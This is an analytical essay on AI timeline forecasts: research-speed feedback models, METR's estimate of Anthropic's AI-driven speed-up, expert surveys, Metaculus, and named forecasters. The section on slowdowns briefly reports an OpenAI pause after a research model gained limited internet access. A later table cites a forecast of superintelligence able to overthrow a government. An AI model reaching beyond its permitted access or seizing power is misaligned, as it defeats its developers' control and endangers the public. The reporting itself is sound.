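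Modellers express this with a number $r$, which is how many times the speed of research doubles when the total research effort doubles once. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, at twice the speed, so it lasts

$$b = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses this formula to compare different versions of the loop. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, holds steady if it equals 1 and fades if it is below 1. In each column of the table, the first doubling takes a year.

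| | $r = 2$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per doubling, compared with the last | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| All four | 2.6 years | 4 years | 15 years |

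When $r$ is 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that any number of them would fit into 41 months. Taken literally, the formula implies that research would then be infinitely fast. That can't happen, so $r$ must eventually fall, if only because algorithms can only get so good. The formula doesn't determine whether $r$ would fall just above the level of the best humans or far beyond it.

Unlike the imaginary company, a real one buys more chips every year, so its progress would slow less than the last column suggests. People also still do some of its research. If they do a tenth of the work and never get faster, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the research by at most ten times. The feedback loop therefore stays weak until AI can do nearly all of the research, so forecasters first try to predict when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive.

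### Research taste

The AI Futures Project's model divides AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming. In the second, it acquires *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Once its taste matches the best human researcher's, it counts as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and the third stage begins, in which AI improves itself without human researchers.

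Taste matters so much in this model because chips are scarce. AI that programs faster can set up more experiments, but those experiments then have to wait for chips. AI with better taste learns more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland estimates that a top researcher's experiments are worth about four times as much as a median researcher's, so an AI whose taste improved from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's would get about four times as much out of the same chips.

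The project's estimate of how fast AI's taste improves is mostly a guess, based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range at other skills. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take a median of 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.8. The doublings got shorter in 38 percent of simulations, so a self-sustaining explosion was possible but less likely than not in the model. In the other simulations, more chips and better coding could still speed up progress.

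Tom Davidson and Houlden approach the same question through efficiency. They use the decline in the computing power AI needs to reach a given level of performance to estimate whether software could keep improving at an accelerating pace on a fixed supply of chips. Efficiency is easier to measure than taste, but past gains came while companies were also adding chips for experiments, so they are an uncertain guide to what researchers could do without adding more.

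The date given by an earlier model of Davidson's depends heavily on its inputs. The model splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, then estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

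### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, published on 10 November 2026, covers two kinds of AI: SAR, which would replace a company's human researchers, and TED-AI, which would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

The forecasters also describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is not quite the same as being the best in every field. An AI could replace a typical accountant without matching the best one. In the project's 2025 model, an AI qualifies as TED-AI if it could take over 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. An AI might pass this test and still lose to the best person in many fields. Some of the probability that the forecasters give to TED-AI may therefore be for AI that is not the best in every field.

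#### From METR's figures to a date

Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's estimated speed-up of 1.9 and its guess that AI caused 80 percent of the increase. This matches the simplest calculation, in which AI adds 80 percent of 0.9, or about 0.7. Another reasonable calculation assumes that progress would be 1.18 times the old pace without AI's help, and divides 1.9 by 1.18 to get 1.6. The difference is trivial compared with METR's uncertainty, since the first method gives 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3.

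They then estimate when SAR will arrive in several ways.

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates | The speed-ups that researchers report for their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
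| Speed-up per index point | How much each point on the capability index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software progress that feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further. It gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the settings. It is the most useful of the simple methods for a sceptic because it does not rely on an intelligence explosion, though it does assume that the recent pace was not a temporary jump.

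Extending the staff estimates means assuming exponential growth, and the resulting date depends heavily on the starting point. A similar calculation from August estimated when an automated coder would arrive. According to Lifland and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If AI had made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, near the top of the range from METR's 2026 experiment, the date would be May 2029. If instead the gain doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after an adjustment, the date would be November 2027.

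Those surveys may not support such a precise growth rate. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey.

Another weakness of the automation levels is that human researchers would still be needed even if Claude led all of Anthropic's research work, because a person still supervises the work that Claude "leads". Claude led under 1 percent of that work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100 percent in early 2028, and a curve that steepens in the middle reaches it sooner, but the last few tasks could take much longer to automate than the first few.

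Each point on the capability index also seems to add more to research speed than the one before. Extending that trend gives December 2027 if the staff estimates are accurate. If AI instead did no meaningful research a year ago, the whole speed-up has come since then, so the trend is steeper and gives July 2027.

Davidson's toy model puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if software progress can speed itself up without more chips. The model estimates how fast an intelligence explosion would be if one happened, and is not evidence that one will happen.

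#### The filtered model

The most elaborate method starts with the project's full model, which has many uncertain settings. Each simulation draws its own combination of settings and produces its own history of AI. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for reaching SAR was February 2027.

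This is earlier than the straight-line date because AI speeds up research further in the remaining simulations, and because in the median one, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Requiring the simulations also to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the dates later, because it excludes many that grew even faster to reach 1.7 by November.

Other evidence about AI's research taste is mixed. The research group P-Zero found in preliminary tests that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but only on tasks with checkable results. But models designed useless tests for METR, and OpenAI's researchers complained of models' poor judgment. An AI that picks good experiments when the goal is clear could still be far worse than a median researcher at deciding what to work on. If so, the filtered model starts from too high a level of taste.

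Using these methods and their own judgment, the forecasters predicted that SAR will likely arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

The dates in the table are all within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from one company, Anthropic, over much the same months. If Anthropic made a one-time jump with its Mythos models, or was catching up with OpenAI, most of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

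### How much depends on METR's report

Less than three months before METR's report, the project's own model gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 a probability of under 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake by trying different settings and changes to the model, but reached no strong conclusions. They warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn their main findings.

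A result that surprising can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. Filtering assumes that the measurement is right. Suppose instead that the 4 percent was a fair estimate, and that METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if AI really had sped up progress by 1.7 times or more. The probability of such a speed-up then rises to

$$\frac{0.04 \times 10}{0.04 \times 10 + 0.96} \approx 0.29.$$

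That is a huge increase, but the speed-up is still less likely than not. The forecasters would probably reply that a flaw in the model made the original 4 percent too low, and they may well be right. But they used the same model to get the date of February 2027, and they can't tell how the flaw affects the later stages without knowing what it is.

They say METR's report influenced them more than any other source. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it, and Lorica notes that METR itself lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR's figure for all developers together, 1.4, would imply a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3.

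Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed position within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not in computing power for experiments. If Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Ryan Greenblatt predicts 1.24 times as much progress with no extra help from AI, which would leave a factor of about 1.5 for everything else, including AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did add chips, because a company has good reason to let its researchers run more experiments when they become more productive.

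The part of the speed-up that comes from moving chips to experiments can't keep doubling, because a company will run out of chips to take from its customers and training runs. One could still credit AI with that part, since its help was the reason for adding the chips, but this matters little for forecasting.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as they report. In their informal polls in October 2026, they reported working 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier shown that working 7 times as fast would be enough to explain an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times, but now thinks even 7 is implausible. If a team has to be 49 times as large to work 7 times as fast, a sevenfold speed-up from AI would mean Anthropic should be willing to fire 98 percent of its researchers to keep its best models. OpenAI's staff would have given up 40 percent of their team to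 keep their best models, which by the same reasoning means AI makes each person only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

That last figure is probably too low, as Tadepalli accepts, because OpenAI asked its staff to compare its best models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. Their answers therefore leave out what AI had contributed by then. But the gap between 1.1 and 1.7 is large, and a forecaster who starts from 1.1 has no reason to expect SAR in February. Anthropic could help settle the matter by asking its researchers OpenAI's question with no AI as the baseline.

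Tadepalli observes that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models, although its figures for automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research decided which company was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should fall further behind. DeepMind's progress suggests that this help isn't decisive, but the company also has enormous computing power and may have caught up for that reason.

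### Harder ideas, scarce chips and slow training

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, partly because research tends to give diminishing returns. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, AI researchers could get much faster and still make progress at an ordinary pace.

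The example is better evidence that ideas get harder to find than that this would prevent an explosion. Research effort doubled about four times as the number of researchers grew 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. If the speed of research had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, $r$ would have been about 5, far more than an explosion requires. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, if each idea helps enough.

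Chip research didn't explode, because faster chips did little of the work of designing the next ones, whereas AI might do all of the work of designing the next AI. That doesn't mean $r$ is 5 for AI research, and the project's own median of 0.8 for taste alone is below the threshold for an explosion. Diminishing returns are certain, but it isn't known whether they are steep enough to stop the feedback loop. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no sign so far that returns are diminishing enough to prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis.

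Computing power is a more immediate problem. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* identifies two main obstacles, a fixed supply of chips and the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. It concludes that both would slow progress but have plausible workarounds. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them each year.

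This works well for small experiments, but less well if researchers have to test ideas on models about as large as the company's best one. Each time algorithms improve, the company uses the gain to train a more capable model, so a full-sized test still takes as many chips as before. Much depends on how often small tests predict full-size results. Good research taste would help too, since part of it is knowing which small results to trust.

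Training time is easier to reduce, but doing so makes each new model a smaller improvement than it could have been. If algorithms become four times as efficient, a company could train a model with four times the effective compute in the usual 100 days, or one with twice the effective compute in 50 days. A company in a hurry can keep shortening its training runs in this way.

The AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in August 2026, which made the later stages somewhat slower and very fast intelligence explosions less likely. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also allows for unforeseen delays. In a quarter of his simulations, going from an automated coder to TED-AI takes at least six months, regardless of the speed the model calculates. Lifland pushes his dates back a little because training data may run short. A software-driven explosion would need few new power stations,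 so it could avoid one of the limits that Genewein and colleagues discuss, but it would not avoid a data shortage.

These obstacles weaken the forecast for TED-AI more than the one for SAR. The straight-line method reaches SAR in 2027 with no further acceleration, so that date could hold even if the loop turned out to be weak. Reaching TED-AI by the end of the same year requires AI to improve very quickly after SAR arrives, which is when scarce chips and long training runs would matter most.

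### From AI research to every other field

A forecaster might give SAR a 75 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50 percent chance. If TED-AI can only come after SAR, this forecaster is giving TED-AI a two-in-three chance of arriving by then if SAR does. If SAR arrived in July 2027, an AI that is superhuman at one job would have less than six months to match or beat the best people at nearly every job.

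METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so, as Tadepalli points out, it contains no evidence about whether AI would then match experts in other fields. People who expect AI to take decades to match experts in every field often agree that it may soon automate AI research, but they think it will then get stuck for lack of data from other fields.

The project's model converts research ability to general ability in a way its authors call very rough. Looking only at simulations in which AI masters programming early may then make the result more dramatic than the evidence justifies. In the 2025 model, 17 percent of all simulations had doublings that shortened at least as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*, compared with 35 percent of those in which AI mastered programming by 2027. Part of this link comes from the authors' assumption that an AI whose coding improves quickly will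 also improve quickly in research taste. A measurement showing fast progress now therefore makes the later explosion look faster too, partly because of that assumption.

There are good arguments that TED-AI would quickly follow SAR. A SAR would be at least as good as any person at finding new ways for AI to learn, and a method that needed less data would help in law, medicine and business at once. Mowshowitz expects a short gap for this reason. Kokotajlo has suggested that even without such a method, AI companies could make up for inefficient learning by training on the experience of all their customers' agents. A million agents doing office work could gather more experience of it in a week than any person does in a career.

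But much of what experts know comes from waiting to see how things turn out. It may take 20 years to learn whether a pension fund has a good investment strategy, and adding more agents wouldn't shorten that time. The agents could study past cases, as people do, though much of the relevant information was never written down. As in medicine, AI could still outperform people by learning as much from each case as the best of them do, which today's models generally don't.

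In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from automating programming to far surpassing the best humans at virtually everything within a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would do so within three. That path is longer than the one from SAR to TED-AI, so his estimates don't contradict the new forecast, which he co-wrote. But they show that he recently thought the later stages were more likely to take years than months. METR's report doesn't cover the last step, so the older doubts about that step still apply. SAR in 2027 is a serious possibility, but the evidence for TED-AI in the same year is much weaker.

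### What counts as a slowdown

Both forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Until August 2026, the project had not settled whether its dates allowed for slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed they did not. That month, it decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible.

The condition has already failed by that stricter standard. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pauses totalled less than a month and affected one company,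 so few people would call them substantial. But they show that a leading company will stop its most important work when it thinks it has lost control of a model, even with rivals close behind.

A slightly longer pause would change the outcome. The straight-line method puts SAR in July or September 2027. If every leading company stopped for six months before then and made no progress in the meantime, SAR would arrive between January and March 2028, and the 2027 forecast would be wrong. In practice, researchers would still have ideas during the pause and new chips would still arrive, so the delay might be less than six months. If only one company paused, the date might not change at all, since SAR arrives when the first company builds it.

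Small differences in growth can have just as large an effect. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even with no slowdown.

Lifland and colleagues hope the condition in their forecast is not met. They think companies are not on track to build a SAR whose goals match what people want, and that letting such a system improve itself would be extremely dangerous. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments took this advice, 2027 could end without a SAR, which would leave the forecast untested.

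## What surveys, forecasting platforms and named experts predict

The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 comes from a few colleagues who share a model. Larger groups give much later dates. The median expert on one panel says 2050, and AI researchers in the largest survey of their field gave 2047 for one question and 2116 for another that sounds almost the same. Whether any of these dates is evidence against 2027 depends on who answered, what they thought the question meant, and how the forecasts could be checked.

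### The largest survey of AI researchers

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their answers predate reasoning models and AI's later work in mathematics. Grace and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Sarma and colleagues still treated the survey as the latest large one in early 2026.

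The median date was 2047 for the question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median was 2116 for the question about "full automation of labor", which exists once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date predicted for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. A likelier explanation is that "task" made respondents think of something short that a computer might do in a test, while "occupation" made them think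 of a nurse or a plumber.

Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked for dates. Some respondents estimated the chance of the event by given years, and others estimated the year by which it would reach a given chance. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's numbers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50 percent. This can hide disagreement. If half the respondents give an event a 90 percent chance by 2040 and the other half give it 10 percent, the average reaches 50 percent in 2040, although no respondent gave that probability. Assuming that science continued without disruption, the average in 2023 was a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, the date that now makes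 headlines.

Their threshold is also harder to meet in one way than the best-in-every-field threshold, because "every task" includes physical work. An AI could outperform every physicist and lawyer and still not meet it if no robot could repair a boiler.

In a similar survey a year earlier, the median forecasts were 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations. The all-tasks median had moved 13 years earlier in just one year, so a survey three years old is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

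### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids that problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from April and May 2026.

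Under the panel's definition, an AGI must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The computing cost of running it can be at most five times the cost of the human labour it replaces. The question is settled when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists.

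The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving this century, and the experts gave a 20 percent chance that it will not. An ordinary median forecast is the year when the overall chance reaches 50 percent. That happens when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 / 0.8), which is around 2057 on a straight line between the experts' figures. The chance by 2039 likewise falls from 25 to 20 percent. These figures are rough because medians from different people do not combine exactly, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" still overstates the panel's confidence.

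The comparison with people is fairly lenient, since one professional in ten may still be better than the AI. A footnote on the institute's page describes the standard as beating "the top human performance", which is much harder. But the panel's AGI has to succeed in *every* occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI meets the standard. A panellist who thinks AI will overtake most professionals in 2032 and psychotherapists in 2055 should answer 2055.

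Because the question is settled by a vote of the panel, panellists are predicting each other's opinions. The institute misinterpreted one such prediction in the panel's first report. It had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, which the institute presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a panellist certain that only 23 percent would choose "rapid" would give it no chance of a majority. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting the report. The AGI question avoids this problem because panellists estimate the chance of a majority directly.

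#### Slow answers to a fast trend

Panellists also forecast METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling every seven months, the same pace as from 2019 to 2025. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

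Many experts must therefore either expect a sharp slowdown or have answered the two questions without comparing them. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to what the experts expected by December.

Nine months earlier, panellists had rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts may have changed their minds less because they follow AI for a living and less of the news surprised them, or they may have been slow to revise their views.

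The experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30 percent, but AI solved one in the autumn after these forecasts.

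Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the panel's first report as a rebuttal of company leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg. The article fairly summarized what the panel thought then. The panel's later forecasts of when AGI will arrive also predate the autumn's proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. Its two most recent survey waves turned to AI's possible harms and benefits, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

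### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. Users assign probabilities to possible dates, can revise them at any time and earn points for accuracy. The site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

In late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. Because of the criteria Metaculus uses for these terms, the dates are weaker support for the company leaders than they appear.

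The Decoder explains that the weaker question requires a single system to do things that a typical college graduate finds easy. It must solve the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from a picture and without special training. It must also be able to explain how it works and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. By July 2026 AI had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so forecasters must have had little doubt about the SAT. They were mostly predicting when somebody would test one system on the whole list and announce the result.

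The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the betting site Manifold. Judges and participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges are told to ask difficult questions. The system must also do well on questions from many subjects and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. An AI could surpass every scientist in the world and still fail because its robot hands were clumsy, or pass everything without being better than the best person at anything, so the 2030 median isn't a forecast of any of the three thresholds.

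The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved back and forth. It was April 2030 in early 2025 and April 2033 in February 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Five months later it was back in 2030. The last change returned forecasters to their earlier view, but someone who compared only the last two forecasts would think that AGI was suddenly approaching.

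There is good evidence that platforms like this work on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some of the most consequential areas. The questions covered events hours to years ahead, so the results can't show how well anyone predicts an unprecedented event decades away.

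Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms need criteria someone can check, which tends to make the target narrower and easier to reach, and the predicted dates earlier. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that platforms are always "trying to screw you over" with their criteria.

Real-money markets have another problem with distant dates, because they tie up bettors' money until the question settles. If a bettor can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a share certain to pay a dollar in 2050 is worth only about 31 cents today, so reading its price as a probability would give about 31 percent instead of 100 percent.

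Readers could now consult AI forecasters instead of people. Alexander reports that specialised ones equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. It is still unknown how well they do on very unusual questions, such as when AI will surpass every human.

### Forecasts by named people

Individual forecasters often don't define what they are predicting. In September 2026 Musk wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028. Mehta (2026) notes in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that it isn't clear what beating a field involves. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the twelve-month predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions every year, but Lee (2026) observes in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that this one has no definition to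 grade it by.

Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports the figure as provisional. By "minimal AGI" Legg means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, which is close to AGI at the level of the median person.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | What will arrive | When | Stated probability |
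|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | One to two years | None |
| OpenAI, led by Sam Altman | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | None; a target |
| Elon Musk | September 2026 | AI that beats "all fields" | By the end of 2027 or 2028 | None |
| Nathan Benaich | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | None |
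| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | None |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
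| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | One in three, without a slowdown |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | 2026 | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

Only four of the ten rows include a probability. Without one, a date is almost impossible to compare with the others. "Two to three years" might mean that Hassabis thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by then, or a 90 percent chance.

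Some of these forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. Hassabis gives a later date than Legg, but both could be right because Hassabis has a far more demanding system in mind, one that could pass the 1911 test. Mowshowitz's figure for SAR in 2027 is also compatible with Christiano's one-in-three chance of something much more powerful, if superintelligence follows SAR quickly.

#### The sceptics

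The best-known sceptics mostly don't give dates, and when they do, the statements tend to be older. In October 2024 Yann LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He argues that systems trained to predict text lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting each token. In 2026 he co-wrote Goldfeder and colleagues' paper, which rejects AGI as a goal but gives no date for when machines will surpass people at the work that matters.

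Gary Marcus goes further and doubts that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, can reach general intelligence without major additions. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* states this position clearly, but it came out before ChatGPT. Marcus could still be right that something essential is missing, but the essay is weak evidence about 2027 because AI has since done a great deal that it gave readers little reason to expect.

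In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, as electricity did. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace most accountants in 2028, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a company will have an AI better than the best accountant by then, since the threshold depends on what the AI can do, not how many firms have bought it.

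### Which disagreements are about the threshold

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasts often treat as one: a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it; businesses start using it; and it changes productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with company leaders partly because the two sides are predicting different events.

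The gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project is harder to explain. The project's forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which must beat top experts, will arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts give a median of 2050 for an AI that only has to beat the 90th percentile. Because LEAP's threshold is easier on this point, accounting for the different human comparisons makes the disagreement larger.

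Other parts of LEAP's definition make its date later. Suppose the first AI to meet the performance standard costs 5,000 times as much as human labour. To meet the limit of five times, the cost would have to fall a thousandfold, which would take five years if it fell fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. Selling the product and persuading half the panel might take a few more years. The project also assumes no deliberate slowdown, while LEAP's panellists could allow for one. And the panel answered six months earlier, before evidence that changed many minds. Even after generous allowances for all of this, the two forecasts probably still differ by more than a decade. Most of that difference must come from different expectations about AI itself.

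Sarma and colleagues trace such differences to a few questions they call cruxes. One is whether larger versions of today's systems, with modest improvements, can reach general intelligence. Those who think they can note that scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude, and see no reason for them to fail at any particular size. Opponents reply that lower prediction error does not guarantee the abilities today's systems lack, and that developers may use up the supply of good public text between 2026 and 2032.

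The most important version of this objection concerns AI research. Current systems may be unable to become generally intelligent and also unable to invent a design that would be. If so, automated researchers could improve today's methods very quickly and then stop making progress, so SAR would not lead to TED-AI. AI's success at combining known ideas in mathematics is some evidence against this, but only if the next design is also a new combination of known ideas.

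Forecasts also depend on what happens once AI reaches human level. Some people expect continuous progress over several years, and others expect automated research to compress years of progress into months or weeks. A third group thinks a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates AI research and superintelligence, because of limits on hardware, data or ideas. Someone in the third group can accept all of METR's report and still reject Patel's date of 2030.

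The third crux, how fast AI spreads through the economy, matters a great deal to governments and workers but very little to the three thresholds, because an AI could cross all of them without being used outside the lab that built it.

Sarma and colleagues think watching models that cost $10 billion or more to train could settle the first crux. Both sides expect better scores on familiar benchmarks, so the test is whether the models also do well on unfamiliar problems that take many steps or require an understanding of cause and effect. To judge how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, the researchers would track how much of AI research AI does. But they caution that AI may have to do more of the work just to keep progress at its present pace.

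### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Each source leaves out people whose opinions might differ. People who doubt that AI will get far are less likely to become AI researchers, so surveys of them may lean towards early dates. Metaculus attracts people who enjoy forecasting technology. LEAP deliberately includes economists and policy researchers, who may know more about how slowly organisations change and less about how models learn.

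It isn't clear whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who have no special training in forecasting, or to superforecasters, who have no special knowledge of AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters spent months discussing the risks from AI and other technologies, and still disagreed substantially about AI at the end.

Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. This spending doesn't independently support company leaders' predictions, because the leaders who approve it are often the ones making the predictions, and they gain from giving early dates. A company might also spend heavily on a 10 percent chance of superintelligence if it thought that coming second would ruin it.

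Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has his own method to promote, and a public critic of AI would lose some standing by admitting that the companies were right. Commercial interest does not make an early date false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence, especially when none is available to inspect.

### Many revisions, one report

Over about two weeks in November 2026, many well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Mowshowitz attributes this to METR's report on Anthropic, and names the AI Futures Project and Christiano as the most prominent cases. Revisions prompted by the same report are not independent evidence.

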